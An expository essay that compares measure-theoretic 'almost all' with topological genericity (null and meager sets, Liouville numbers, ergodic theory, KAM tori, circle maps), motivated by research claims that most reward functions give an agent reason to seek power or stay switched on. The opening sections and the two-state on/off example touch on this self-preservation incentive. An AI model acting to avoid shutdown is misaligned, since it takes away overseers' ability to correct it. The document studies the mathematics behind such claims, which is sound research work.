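# Topological genericity and measure-theoretic "almost all" in claims about possible goals

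## What "most goals" can mean

Researchers who study artificial agents sometimes make claims about most possible goals. They write a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state an agent can be in, and ask how many reward functions would lead a competent agent to behave in a certain way. Two such claims are that almost every reward function has a unique optimal policy, meaning a single best way for the agent to act, and that most reward functions give an agent reason to stay switched on.

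*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) makes both claims in some form, with different quantifiers. In measure theory, "almost every" means that the reward functions for which the claim fails have total volume zero. The second claim rests on a count. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes a reward function, shuffles its numbers among the states in every possible way, and compares how many of the shuffled versions fall on each side.

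Mathematicians use the same words in still other senses. Oxtoby's textbook *Measure and Category* (1971) uses "most" points in the sense of cardinal number, measure, or category, where "category" is a topological idea unrelated to length or volume. In Tel Aviv University's lecture notes *Measure and category* (2013), "almost all" means "outside a set of measure zero", while "generic" and "most" mean "outside a topologically negligible set". A property that holds in the first way is generic in measure, and one that holds in the second way is topologically generic. The exceptional set, where the property fails, can be negligible in one sense but not in the other. On the real line, it can even be negligible in one sense and contain most points in the other.

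### Goals as points in a space

To call a set of goals large or small, we first need to treat goals as points in a space. This goal space is the set of reward or utility functions that a claim about "most goals" covers. With a finite number n of states, a reward function is a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space, Rⁿ. With three states, for example, the goal that assigns them 1, 0 and 0.5 is the point (1, 0, 0.5). A property of goals then corresponds to a set of points. In the three-state example, the goals that rank the first state above the second fill half of the space, and the goals that rank them equal form a plane.

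Some goals concern a continuum of outcomes instead, such as every possible temperature of a room or every way to divide a budget between two projects. A utility function then assigns a number to each point of an interval, and the natural candidates are the continuous functions. No fixed, finite number of coordinates can describe them all, so their space has infinitely many dimensions. One can measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any point, the sup norm, or by the total area between their graphs. A sequence of functions can converge under the second distance but not the first. For example, suppose the nth function is a spike that starts at height 1 at the left end of the interval and falls to zero within a distance of 1/n. As n grows, the spikes converge to the zero function in area, but their largest difference from it stays at 1.

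What counts as one goal is also a choice. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves every preference between gambles unchanged. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models goals as value functions over the states of the world and, in its more general, continuous framework, keeps a single representative of each class of equivalent functions. Without that step, the space of goals is larger, and many points in it represent the same preferences.

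### Null sets

In measure theory, a set of real numbers is null, or has measure zero, if for every positive number ε some sequence of intervals with total length less than ε covers the set. The rational numbers are null because we can list them in a sequence and cover the first with an interval of length ε/4, the second with one of length ε/8, and so on, for a total length of ε/2. In Rⁿ, boxes replace intervals and volume replaces length. The complement of a null set has full measure, and mathematicians say that it contains almost every point. A point picked uniformly at random from an interval has probability zero of being in a given null set, even though that set may contain points of the interval.

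A null set can also be uncountable. The standard example is the Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the open middle third, then the open middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After n steps, 2ⁿ pieces of length 1/3ⁿ remain, so their total length is (2/3)ⁿ. This tends to zero, so the Cantor set is null. But it has as many points as the whole interval. Its points are the numbers that can be written in base three without the digit 1, and changing every 2 to a 1 and reading the results in base two gives every number from 0 to 1.

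### Meager sets and the Baire category theorem

Topology uses only nearness, not length. A set is open if every point in it has some room around it that also lies in the set. An interval without its endpoints is open, for example. A set is dense if it has at least one point in every non-empty open set. The rationals are dense in the line because every interval, however short, contains fractions.

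A set is nowhere dense if its closure (the set together with all limits of sequences of its points) contains no non-empty open set. On the line, this means that every interval contains a smaller interval that misses the set completely. The Cantor set is nowhere dense because after n steps of its construction no remaining piece is longer than 1/3ⁿ, so no interval survives all the steps. The rationals are not nowhere dense, because every interval contains rational numbers.

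Suppose the goals with some defect form a nowhere dense set. Then any goal with the defect can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount into one that lacks it, and the new goal can be chosen so that sufficiently small further changes do not bring the defect back.

A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and its complement is comeager (older texts use "residual"). René Baire introduced the notion in 1899 under the name "first category". The rationals are meager because there are countably many of them and each one alone is nowhere dense, so the irrationals are comeager. But the rationals are also dense, so every irrational number has rationals arbitrarily close to it, without the margin of safety described in the last paragraph.

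The Baire category theorem is the reason a meager set, which is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, can be treated as small. In a complete metric space, the complement of every meager set is dense, so no non-empty open set is meager. A metric space is a set with a distance, and it is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of the space. To prove the theorem on the real line, suppose A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are nowhere dense sets. Any interval contains a closed interval that misses A₁, that one contains a closed interval that misses A₂, and so on. These nested intervals have at least one point in common, and that point belongs to none of the sets. The last step needs completeness, because in a space with gaps the intervals might have no common point.

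Without this guarantee, "comeager" can fail to distinguish large sets from small ones. In the space of rational numbers, for example, each point is nowhere dense and there are only countably many points, so the entire space is meager. Every subset is then both meager and comeager, so every property is topologically generic, and so is its negation.

The same can happen with spaces of utility functions. The continuous functions on an interval are complete under the sup norm, so Baire's theorem applies to them. They are not complete under the area distance, because a sequence of ever steeper ramps can converge to a function with a jump, which is not continuous. Adding more functions does not necessarily help. Oxtoby considers all functions on an interval that have an ordinary (Riemann) integral, again with the area distance, and counts two functions as one if the area between them is zero. Every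 such function stays between −M and M for some whole number M. Take one of them and raise it by 2M + 1 on a short interval of length c. The new function is close to the old one if c is small, but no function that stays between −M and M comes within c of it. So for each M, the functions that stay between −M and M form a nowhere dense set, and the whole space is the union of countably many such sets. The space is therefore meager in itself, and calling a property of utility functions "topologically generic" in it is uninformative because every property is.

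The opposite failure is also possible. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, a paper on the philosophy of probability, Belot (2013) points out that when the natural numbers are treated as a space of their own, each single number is an open set, so even nonempty finite subsets are not meager. The same is true of a goal space with finitely many states and only whole-number rewards. Its only meager set is the empty one, so a property is topologically generic there only if every goal has it.

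A countable union of null sets is null, and a countable union of meager sets is meager. For null sets, if intervals of total length less than ε/2 cover the first set, intervals of total length less than ε/4 cover the second, and so on, then all the intervals together have total length less than ε. For meager sets, the result follows because each one is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, so a countable union of them is too. Nowhere dense sets themselves are only closed under finite unions, since the rationals are a countable union of single points but are dense in the line. An author who wants to show that a typical goal has none of the defects on a list can therefore treat them one at a time, even if the list is countably infinite. This argument doesn't work if there is a separate defect for every real number, because the whole line is a union of single points, each of which is both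 null and meager.

### Degrees, and what each notion depends on

For claims about goals, the most important difference between the two notions is that measure comes in degrees. Under a probability distribution over goals, one set can have measure one third and another two thirds, which makes the second twice as large. Category only classifies a set as meager, comeager or neither. In the interval from 0 to 1, the set of numbers below 0.001 and the set of numbers below 0.999 are both classified as neither, because each set contains an interval and so does its complement. Category therefore has no version of "more than half" or "nine times out of ten". A claim that 60% of reward functions lead to some behaviour must rest on a measure or a count.

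That figure depends on the measure. Rⁿ has infinite volume, so it has no uniform probability distribution, and a percentage of "all reward functions" has no meaning until someone chooses a distribution. Suppose two states have rewards x and y, and we want to know how often x is more than twice y. If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the answer is 25%. If each reward is instead the square of such a number, the answer is about 35%, even though the possible goals and the property are the same.

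Whether a set of goals has probability zero depends less on the choice of distribution. For example, the goals for which x is exactly twice y lie on a line, which has probability zero under both distributions. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that two different weighted sums of the rewards are equal with probability zero under any distribution that has a density. This can fail for distributions without a density. If a fair coin flip decides whether each state has reward 0 or 1, two states have the same reward half of the time.

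Category requires a choice of topology but not of a measure. In Rⁿ this rarely causes trouble, because the usual ways to measure distance all give the same open sets. Belot counts it as a strength of meager sets that they stay meager when the scale is continuously stretched. Null sets don't always stay null. A suitable stretching of the interval from 0 to 1 turns the Cantor set, which has length zero, into a set of length one half. Both notions are harder to apply in spaces of functions, where different distances can give different open sets, as the spikes showed, and there is no default measure like volume. Mathematicians use shy and prevalent sets as a partial substitute, which extend "almost every" to infinite dimensions.

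### Decision processes and optimal policies

Both opening claims concern a standard model of an agent, the finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ. A policy is a rule that picks one action in each state. Its value from a given starting state is the expected sum of discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every starting state. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that an optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. There may be several,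 but they all have the same value from any given starting state.

For a fixed policy and starting state, the value is a weighted sum of the entries of the reward vector. Each weight is the expected discounted number of visits to a state, and Turner and colleagues call the list of these weights a visit distribution. It depends on the environment and the policy but not on the rewards, so comparing two policies for all possible goals at once means comparing their visit distributions.

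A machine has two states, "on" and "off", and two buttons. In the "on" state, the first button keeps the machine running and the second switches it off. In the "off" state, neither button does anything. The reward is x for being on and y for being off. A machine that starts on and stays on collects x/(1 − γ) in total, while one that switches off at once collects x + γy/(1 − γ), so staying on is better exactly when x is greater than y. The best course is unique except on the line x = y, which is null and nowhere dense. The goals that favour staying on form the half-plane where x is greater than y. This half-plane is neither meager nor comeager, so deciding whether it contains "most" goals requires a measure or a count. It contains exactly half of them if the two rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

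The example also shows that the first claim is loosely worded. In *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026), the optimal policies are those that pick one of the best available actions in each state, so an optimal policy is unique only if every state has a single best action. But the two buttons have the same effect in the "off" state, so every reward function has at least two optimal policies for this machine, which differ only in the button they press in that state. Turner avoids the problem by stating instead that almost every reward function has a unique optimal visit distribution at each state.

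## 1899 to 1943: splitting the real line into a null set and a meager set

Null and meager are very different notions of smallness, although the rationals, the Cantor set and the line x = y in the plane are small in both senses. The real line splits into a null set and a meager set, so each piece is negligible in one sense and contains nearly every point in the other. Oxtoby proves this in a few lines.

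### The decomposition

Suppose we list the rational numbers as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each whole number n, we put an open interval of length 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵏ around each qₖ and let Gₙ be the union of these intervals. Gₙ is open because it is a union of open intervals. It is also dense, meaning that it meets every open interval on the line, however short, because it contains every rational. The lengths of the intervals add up to 1/2ⁿ, so the total length of Gₙ is at most 1/2ⁿ. For example, G₁₀ is made of intervals of length 1/2048, 1/4096 and so on, so its total length is at most 1/1024.

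Let B be the set of points that belong to every Gₙ, and let A be its complement. B is null because it lies inside every Gₙ and the total length of Gₙ tends to zero. Each Gₙ is open and dense, so its complement is nowhere dense. A is the union of these countably many complements, so A is meager and B is comeager. A also has full measure, since B is null.

Besides the rationals, B contains uncountably many irrational numbers, which lie extremely close to infinitely many of the rationals on the list. The rationals are meager, so if B contained nothing else, the line would be the union of two meager sets, B and its complement, and would itself be meager, contradicting Baire's theorem.

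An author can safely discard countably many null sets of goals, or countably many meager sets. The decomposition also shows that discarding one of each is not safe, because together they can contain every goal.

### Liouville numbers

The set B looks contrived because it depends on the order in which we list the rationals. Number theory has a more natural example, the set of Liouville numbers. An irrational number z is a Liouville number if, for every whole number n, some fraction p/q with q greater than 1 lies within 1/qⁿ of z. One such number is 0.110001000..., which has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials) and zeros everywhere else. Cutting it off after the sixth place gives a fraction with denominator q = 10⁶ and an error of about 10⁻²⁴, or 1/q⁴. Joseph Liouville used these numbers to prove that some numbers are transcendental, meaning that they solve no polynomial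 equation with whole-number coefficients.

The proof that the Liouville numbers are comeager and null is close to the one for B. For each n, the intervals that extend 1/qⁿ to either side of every fraction p/q with q at least 2 have a union that is open and contains every rational, so it is dense. The Liouville numbers are the irrationals in all of these open sets, which makes them comeager. Oxtoby calculates that the intervals needed to cover the Liouville numbers between −1 and 1 have total length at most 5/(n − 2). This bound tends to zero as n grows, so the Liouville numbers there are null, and a similar bound holds on any longer stretch of the line.

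The Liouville numbers are small in an even stronger sense, because they have Hausdorff dimension zero. For any positive power, even 0.001, we can cover them with short intervals whose lengths, each raised to that power, have a sum as small as we like. Tel Aviv University's *Typical functions like to embed* (2013), a later chapter of the lecture notes on measure and category, uses them to show that a set of dimension zero can be comeager. The Cantor set is meager but has dimension about 0.63, so it is larger than the Liouville numbers by this standard.

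### The law of large numbers

Coin tosses are a more telling case for questions about prediction. The results of tossing a fair coin forever can be written as a sequence of ones and zeros. The strong law of large numbers states that the frequency of ones tends to 1/2 with probability one. After n tosses, the chance that the frequency is at least 0.1 away from 1/2 is at most 1,875/n². Adding up these bounds, the chance of any such deviation after toss N is less than 1,875/N, which tends to zero as N grows. The same argument works for smaller margins, with larger constants. The sequences whose frequencies fail to converge to 1/2 are therefore the union of the null sets for the margins 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and a countable union of null sets is null. *Hausdorff's forgotten proof that almost all numbers are normal* (2021) presents a proof of the more general result that almost every number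 is normal, meaning that in every base, each finite string of digits appears as often as it would among random digits.

In the sense of category, the opposite is true. Aveni and Leonetti (2021) give a short proof in *Most numbers are not normal*, and binary sequences show how it works. Suppose a sequence starts with 100 ones. Adding 9,900 zeros brings the frequency of ones down to 1%, and then adding 980,000 ones brings it up to 99%. Every sequence with these first 990,000 digits has made both swings, whatever comes later. We can extend any other finite start in the same way, and the sequences that share a given start form an open set. So, for any given position, the sequences whose frequency of ones stays above 1% from that position onwards form a nowhere dense set. The same holds for every other rational threshold above zero, and for frequencies that stay below any rational threshold short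 of 100%. Outside the union of these countably many sets, the frequency of ones swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1.

The sequences that obey the law of large numbers therefore form a meager set of full measure. Aveni and Leonetti's theorem is stronger. For comeager many sequences, the frequency of ones keeps returning arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, and the positions at which it is close to a given value make up a non-negligible share of all positions. The frequencies of longer strings behave similarly in every base.

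If changing finitely many digits of a sequence never affects whether it has a property, and the set of sequences with that property is not too irregular, then the property has probability 0 or 1, and the set is either meager or comeager. Oxtoby proves both of these zero-one laws and uses the law of large numbers to show that a set can have probability 1 and still be meager. Only the probability is useful to someone betting on the coin. The topological argument depends on 9,900 zeros in a row being possible, but not on their probability, which is 1/2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

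### The Banach–Mazur game

The Polish mathematician Stanisław Mazur invented a game around 1928 that gives a more concrete meaning to "meager". In one version, Alice and Bob build an infinite binary sequence by taking turns adding a block of digits of any finite length, with Alice going first. Alice wins if the finished sequence belongs to a set S agreed on in advance, and otherwise Bob wins. In Mazur's original version, the players choose smaller and smaller intervals, each inside the last.

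Bob has a winning strategy if and only if S is meager. If S is the union of nowhere dense sets S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, Bob can win by adding digits on his nth turn that rule out Sₙ. Mazur conjectured the converse, that Bob has a winning strategy only if S is meager, and entered the problem in the Scottish Book, a notebook of open problems, with a bottle of wine as the prize. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Banach Mazur game*, Stefan Banach wrote in the book on August 4, 1935 that the conjecture was true, but never published a proof. Oxtoby's textbook contains a proof, along with the matching result that Alice has a winning strategy if and only if S contains all but a meager set of the sequences with some particular start. For some very irregular sets, neither player has a winning strategy.

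Suppose S is the set of sequences in which the frequency of ones tends to 1/2. Then Bob wins by adding enough zeros on every turn to bring the frequency below 1%. Alice can bring it back near 1/2 each time, but she can't stop him from lowering it again. His strategy relies on being able to add long blocks. If each player could add only one digit per turn, Alice would win by always playing the opposite of Bob's last digit, which keeps the frequency close to 1/2.

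So a set is meager if an opponent who can intervene repeatedly, with no limit on the size of each intervention, can always keep the outcome outside the set. A claim that a goal with some defect is "topologically exceptional" is closer to this than to a statement about random draws. Whether the claim is relevant to an actual goal depends on how that goal came about.

### Fat Cantor sets

Even a single nowhere dense set can take up most of an interval. To build one, Belot chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and changes the construction of the Cantor set so that it removes less. The first step removes an open interval of length α/2 from the middle of the interval from 0 to 1. The second removes an open interval of length α/8 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, and in general the nth step removes a total length of α/2ⁿ. The removed lengths add up to α, so the remaining set, called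 a fat Cantor set, has measure 1 − α, which is 0.9 if α is 0.1. After n steps every remaining piece is shorter than 1/2ⁿ, so the final set contains no interval and is nowhere dense.

cp4space's *Meagre sets and null sets*, a post on a mathematics blog, builds the decomposition of the line from such sets. The union of fat Cantor sets with measures 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on is meager but has measure 1. Copies of this union in every interval between consecutive whole numbers give a meager set whose complement is null.

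For goals, this limits what we can learn from a proof that a defect is nowhere dense. If the goals with the defect form a fat Cantor set of measure 0.9, an arbitrarily small change to such a goal can remove the defect, but a goal drawn uniformly at random will have it with probability 0.9.

### Stretching the scale

A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. On an interval, it can stretch some parts and squeeze others without tearing or folding. Meager sets stay meager under every homeomorphism because the definition uses only open sets. Null sets may not stay null. For example, a homeomorphism can stretch the ordinary Cantor set, which has length zero, into a set of length one half.

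Let g be a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 but is constant on every gap in the Cantor set. It equals 1/2 on the middle third, 1/4 and 3/4 on the two gaps from the next step, and so on. Then let h(x) = (x + g(x))/2, which is continuous and strictly increasing. It halves the length of every gap. For example, it sends the gap from 1/3 to 2/3 to the interval from 5/12 to 7/12. The gaps have total length 1, so their images have total length 1/2. Since h maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, the image of the Cantor set has the remaining length, 1/2.

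Oxtoby shows that homeomorphisms can also shrink sets. For any meager set in the interval, comeager many homeomorphisms map it to a null set. On the whole line, a set is meager exactly when some homeomorphism maps it into a countable union of closed null sets.

Belot counts this invariance in favour of category because spaces of hypotheses usually have a topology but no natural distance or measure. A verdict that changes with the scale looks arbitrary if nobody can say which scale is right. This argument is weaker than it first appears. The map h is an unusual rescaling, and any rescaling whose derivative is continuous and always positive, such as a change of units, leaves null sets null. Anyone who starts with a probability distribution can also carry it over to the new scale, which gives the Cantor set the same probability as before, whatever its new length.

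Invariance is also a limitation, because a verdict that survives every continuous stretching can't reflect how likely anything is. In *Category and Measure*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Taylor (2007) shares another contributor's impression that measure is the more robust notion for physics, and suggests that this may be because measure has degrees between null and full. Taylor then doubts this explanation. By a theorem of Henri Lebesgue, as we zoom in on almost any point, the share of the surrounding interval that a measurable set occupies tends to either 0 or 1, which resembles the all-or-nothing verdicts of category. But the theorem concerns only what happens very close to a point, so measure still has degrees on the interval as a whole.

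Category depends on a choice as well, namely the topology. The Tel Aviv notes compare three topologies on infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1:

| When two sequences count as close | What a topologically typical sequence is like |
|---|---|
| Their early terms are nearly equal | Its values come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, and no value repeats |
| Their early terms are exactly equal | It takes every rational value infinitely often |
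| All their terms are nearly equal | Its values form a nowhere dense set, and no value repeats |

Continuously stretching the scale does not make any of these descriptions of "close" the right one.

### The Sierpiński–Erdős duality

In pure set theory, null sets and meager sets behave so similarly that mathematicians looked for an exact correspondence. Wacław Sierpiński found one in 1934, assuming the continuum hypothesis, which is that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the whole line. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this hypothesis. His correspondence was a bijection (a one-to-one pairing) of the line with itself that turns null sets into meager sets and whose inverse turns meager sets into null sets. He asked whether a single bijection could do both. Paul Erdős proved in *Some Remarks on Set Theory* (1943) that one could, again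 assuming the continuum hypothesis.

The proof starts from the division of the line into a meager set A and a null set B. Under the continuum hypothesis, we can cut B into uncountably many meager pieces so that a set is meager exactly when A and countably many of these pieces cover it. Similarly, we can cut A into null pieces so that a set is null exactly when B and countably many of those pieces cover it. Erdős's bijection pairs each piece of B with a piece of A and swaps them.

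As a result, any true statement that involves only null sets, meager sets and pure set theory stays true when we swap the words "null" and "meager". For example, a set that shares only countably many points with every meager set is null, and the same is true with the two words swapped. If the continuum hypothesis holds, we therefore cannot use an argument of this kind to favour one notion over the other.

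The duality does not imply that measure and category agree about any particular set, or that every theorem about measure has a counterpart for category. The bijection is not Borel measurable, so it cannot be built from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits. It also cannot preserve addition. Bartoszyński proved this for the space of binary sequences in *A note on duality between measure and category*, and Balka (2012) extended the result to a large class of spaces, including the real line, in *Duality between measure and category in uncountable locally compact abelian Polish groups*. For this reason, *Topological Erdős similarity conjecture and strong measure zero sets* (2024) notes, the dual of a theorem often needs a separate proof. The duality is consistent with the failure of the law of large numbers for category, because digit frequencies are not purely set-theoretic either.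 Claims about agents' goals usually involve sums and averages of rewards, so the duality does not cover them.

Without the continuum hypothesis, even the set-theoretic symmetry can fail. Bartoszyński's *Invariants of Measure and Category* explains that the smallest number of null sets with a non-null union is at most the corresponding number for meager sets, and can be strictly smaller. The standard axioms alone therefore cannot prove that Erdős's bijection exists.

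### Every atomless distribution misses a comeager set

The same decomposition works if length is replaced by any atomless probability distribution on the line, meaning one in which no single point has positive probability. As an interval around qₖ shrinks to that point, its probability tends to zero, so for each n we can choose an open interval around qₖ with probability less than 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵏ. For each n, the union of these intervals over all k is open and dense and has probability less than 1/2ⁿ. The intersection of these unions over all n is a comeager set with probability zero. The same proof works in Rⁿ and in any complete metric space with a countable dense set, with small balls in place of intervals. Belot uses this result in an argument about Bayesian rationality and describes it as a strong bias that no evidence can correct.

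In a decision process with finitely many states, a topologically generic reward function assigns a Liouville number to every state. But if we draw the reward function from any distribution with a density, the probability that even one state receives a Liouville number is zero. So proving that a property is topologically generic does not, by itself, show that it has positive probability under a distribution someone might use.

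The missed set depends on the distribution. But Belot also cites a theorem that, for any fixed measurable meager set, the distributions that give it probability zero form a comeager set in the space of distributions. A topologically typical distribution on the line therefore gives the Liouville numbers probability one. This doesn't help anyone who works with densities, because the Tel Aviv notes show that a typical distribution is singular: it is atomless but puts all its probability on a set of length zero.

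Oxtoby constructs a topology on the real line in which the meager sets are exactly the null sets. Every meager set in that topology is also nowhere dense, so the rationals are nowhere dense in it, although they are dense in the usual topology.

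## From 1941: dynamical systems in which the two notions give opposite answers

Null sets and meager sets both come up routinely in the theory of dynamical systems, which studies how states change over time under a fixed rule. Lasse Rempe (2007) gives an example in a post to the same mailing list as Taylor's. The rule is to replace a complex number z with eᶻ, over and over. For all but a meager set of starting points, the resulting sequence comes arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. But for almost every starting point, and so for one picked at random, the sequence keeps returning close only to the points 0, 1, e, eᵉ and so on.

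In classical mechanics, this problem arises both when we ask what a typical starting state of a given system does and when we ask what a typical system is like.

### Ergodicity

The state of a gas of n molecules in a sealed box is a list of 6n numbers, three for the position of each molecule and three for its momentum. The total energy stays constant, so the state moves on a surface of constant energy. The laws of mechanics preserve volume on this surface, and we can scale the total volume to 1. The system is ergodic if, from almost every starting state, the share of time it spends in any given region equals that region's share of the volume. Equivalently, we cannot divide the surface into two regions of positive volume such that no state ever moves from one to the other.

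Ludwig Boltzmann proposed ergodicity in the nineteenth century to explain why gases reach equilibrium when left alone. Frigg and Werndl (2011) set out the reasoning in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*. States in which the gas fills the box evenly take up almost the whole energy surface, while states with all n molecules in the left half take up a share of roughly 1/2ⁿ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 molecules. So an ergodic gas that starts in the left half will almost certainly spread out and then spend nearly all of its time in equilibrium.

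Halmos (1949), in *Measurable Transformations*, illustrates ergodicity with the stirring of a container of water with 0.56% red ink. If the stirring is ergodic, the share of ink in any part of the container, averaged over time, is 0.56%.

The definition depends on measure, which category can't replace. By Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem, a volume-preserving system returns infinitely often to any neighbourhood of its starting state, except for a set of starting states that is both null and meager. In 1931 George Birkhoff proved that from almost every starting state, the share of time spent in a given region converges to a limit. Oxtoby points out that this stronger result generally fails for category, because the starting states with a limit may form only a meager set. The law of large numbers follows from Birkhoff's theorem and also fails for category.

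### The Oxtoby–Ulam theorem

Birkhoff conjectured that ergodicity is the general case among volume-preserving systems. Ulam and Oxtoby confirmed this in the sense of category in *Measure-preserving homeomorphisms and metrical transitivity* (1941). Their systems are volume-preserving homeomorphisms, applied once at each time step. Closeness is again measured by the sup norm, so two homeomorphisms are close if they send every point to nearly the same place. *Spatial discretizations of generic dynamical systems* (2016) states the general theorem: on any compact manifold of dimension at least two, the ergodic maps are comeager among the volume-preserving homeomorphisms. (A compact manifold is a bounded, closed space that looks like Rⁿ near every point, such as a sphere.) The theorem uses both notions of "typical", category for the systems and measure for their starting states.

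One proof, in *Propriétés dynamiques génériques des homéomorphismes conservatifs* (2012), compares the map with a permutation of small cells. Suppose the space is cut into q cells of equal volume, and the map sends each cell almost exactly onto the next in a single cycle through all of them, with a total error that is small compared with the volume of one cell. Any set that the map sends to itself must then fill nearly the same share of every cell. But when the cells are small, a set fills nearly all or nearly none of most of them, so its total volume must be close to 0 or 1. If such approximations exist for ever finer cells, the volume is exactly 0 or 1, and the map is ergodic. Close to any volume-preserving homeomorphism there are others that nearly cycle the cells, and sufficiently small changes to those maps preserve the approximation. The maps with arbitrarily good approximations are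 therefore comeager.

The restriction to volume-preserving maps is essential. Oxtoby considers transitive homeomorphisms of a square, in which the path of some point comes arbitrarily close to every other point. Ergodic homeomorphisms of the square are transitive. Among all homeomorphisms of the square, the transitive ones are nowhere dense, because a small change can make the map send some disc into its own interior after a few steps, and points that enter the disc then stay near the disc's path. A volume-preserving map cannot shrink a disc, and the transitive maps are comeager among volume-preserving homeomorphisms. *Ergodic theory of generic continuous maps* (2012) covers typical homeomorphisms without the restriction. For almost every starting point, long-run averages still exist, but, except on the circle, no single distribution describes them for any set of starting points with positive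 volume.

Markus writes in *Modern Dynamical Systems Theory* (1974) that "what is considered typical depends on the range of possibilities permitted." A circular orbit, for example, is typical if only circles are permitted but a rare special case among ellipses. Similarly, the systems of classical mechanics are negligible in the space of all smooth systems, so a theorem about typical smooth systems need not apply to any of them.

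Category can also conflict with physical intuition. Halmos calls a transformation strongly mixing if, after enough stirring, every part of his container holds about 0.56% ink and continues to do so. We might expect stirring to work this way, but Halmos reports Rokhlin's proof that strongly mixing transformations are meager among all measure-preserving transformations. The topologically typical transformation is only weakly mixing, which allows rare moments when a part's share of ink is far from 0.56%.

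### Smooth systems

The result on ergodicity is different for smooth systems, mainly because of the Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser (KAM) theorem. This theorem, from the 1950s and 1960s, concerns small changes to integrable systems, which have as many independent conserved quantities as degrees of freedom. An example is a set of planets attracted by the sun but not by each other. The state of an integrable system winds at fixed frequencies around a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that may have many dimensions.

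Suppose we add a very small interaction that makes the system nonintegrable. Under certain conditions, the tori on which the frequency ratios are sufficiently irrational survive with only slight distortion. The others break up, and the motion there becomes irregular. The surviving tori occupy a share of the energy surface that tends to 1 as the interaction tends to zero. Such a system isn't ergodic, because we can divide the surviving tori into two groups of positive volume, and no state moves between them. As Frigg and Werndl note, the irregular region has a very small volume but is dense in the energy surface, so the surviving tori resemble a fat Cantor set.

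Markus and Meyer used this theorem to reach the conclusion in the title of their monograph, *Generic Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems are Neither Integrable nor Ergodic* (1974). A Hamiltonian is the function that gives the energy of each state and determines the motion. They considered infinitely differentiable Hamiltonians on a compact space of states, and counted two as close if their values and derivatives are close. A topologically typical Hamiltonian has a single state of lowest energy. Near that state the system behaves almost like a set of independent oscillators, and such a set is integrable, so tori survive at energies just above the minimum.

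Both this theorem and Oxtoby and Ulam's are about category, so they do not show a conflict between measure and category. Their conclusions are opposite because they use different spaces and different notions of closeness. If only positions have to be close, a small change can include large local distortions. For example, a map that shifts points by up to 0.001 within a strip of width 0.000001 is close to the identity in the sup norm, even though its slope reaches about 1,000. Such distortions can carry points across a torus. If derivatives also have to be close, these distortions no longer count as small.

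The smooth maps are also meager in Oxtoby and Ulam's space. For each whole number M, the maps that stretch no distance by more than a factor of M form a closed set. This set is nowhere dense, because adding an arbitrarily small but steep swirl to any map in it gives a map outside it. Every smooth map on a compact manifold belongs to one of these countably many sets. Because the smooth maps are meager, Oxtoby and Ulam's theorem does not imply that even one of them is ergodic.

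Azevedo, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Genericity of ergodicity for Sobolev homeomorphisms*, summarize how the answer changes with smoothness for volume-preserving maps:

| Maps, and what has to be close | What is known about ergodicity |
|---|---|
| Homeomorphisms; positions | Ergodic maps are comeager but contain no open set |
| Maps with one continuous derivative; positions and first derivatives | Some open sets contain only ergodic maps |
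| Maps with more than three derivatives; positions and all these derivatives | Some open sets contain no ergodic maps |

In the middle case, *Spatial discretizations of generic dynamical systems* reports that a typical map either is ergodic and strongly chaotic or has zero Lyapunov exponents, meaning that nearby paths do not separate exponentially fast. Azevedo and colleagues study cases between the first two rows, using a distance that includes the average size of the difference in derivatives, raised to a power p. Ergodic maps are still comeager if p is between 0 and 1, but the question is open for p of 1 or more.

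The number of derivatives also matters for Hamiltonians. Bessa and Lopes Dias (2007) show that zero Lyapunov exponents are very common among typical four-dimensional systems when closeness is measured with two derivatives, and add that the picture "changes radically" with infinitely many. In a blog post on measure and category, Knill writes that mathematicians expect typical smooth systems to have a regular region and a chaotic one, both with positive volume, though this remains a conjecture.

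### The circle map

In a simpler example, the space stays fixed and the two notions disagree about a single parameter. The map

x → x + W + (K/2π) sin(2πx)

moves points around a circle of circumference 1, so x and x + 1 are the same point. It is a standard model of an oscillator under a periodic force. W is the distance that the oscillator would move per step on its own, and K is the strength of the force. We fix K between 0 and 1. The slope of the map is 1 + K cos(2πx), which is always positive, so no two points land in the same place.

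The rotation number is the average distance a point moves per step, and it is the same for every starting point. If it is a fraction p/q in lowest terms, some point returns exactly to its starting position after q steps and p trips around the circle. Every other point either does the same or settles towards such a cycle. Physicists call this mode locking. If the rotation number is irrational, no point returns exactly to where it started.

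The rotation number is 0 if some point doesn't move, which requires W + (K/2π) sin(2πx) = 0 for some x. This equation has a solution whenever W is between −K/2π and K/2π, so an interval of values of W with length K/π gives the rotation number 0. A similar calculation for two steps gives an interval around W = 1/2, with length about K²/4π, on which the rotation number is 1/2. *Pinched Arnol'd tongues for Families of circle maps* (2025) cites Michael Herman's proof that every rational rotation number has an interval of positive length. If the force is a triangle wave instead of a sine, some of the intervals shrink to single points at particular values of K.

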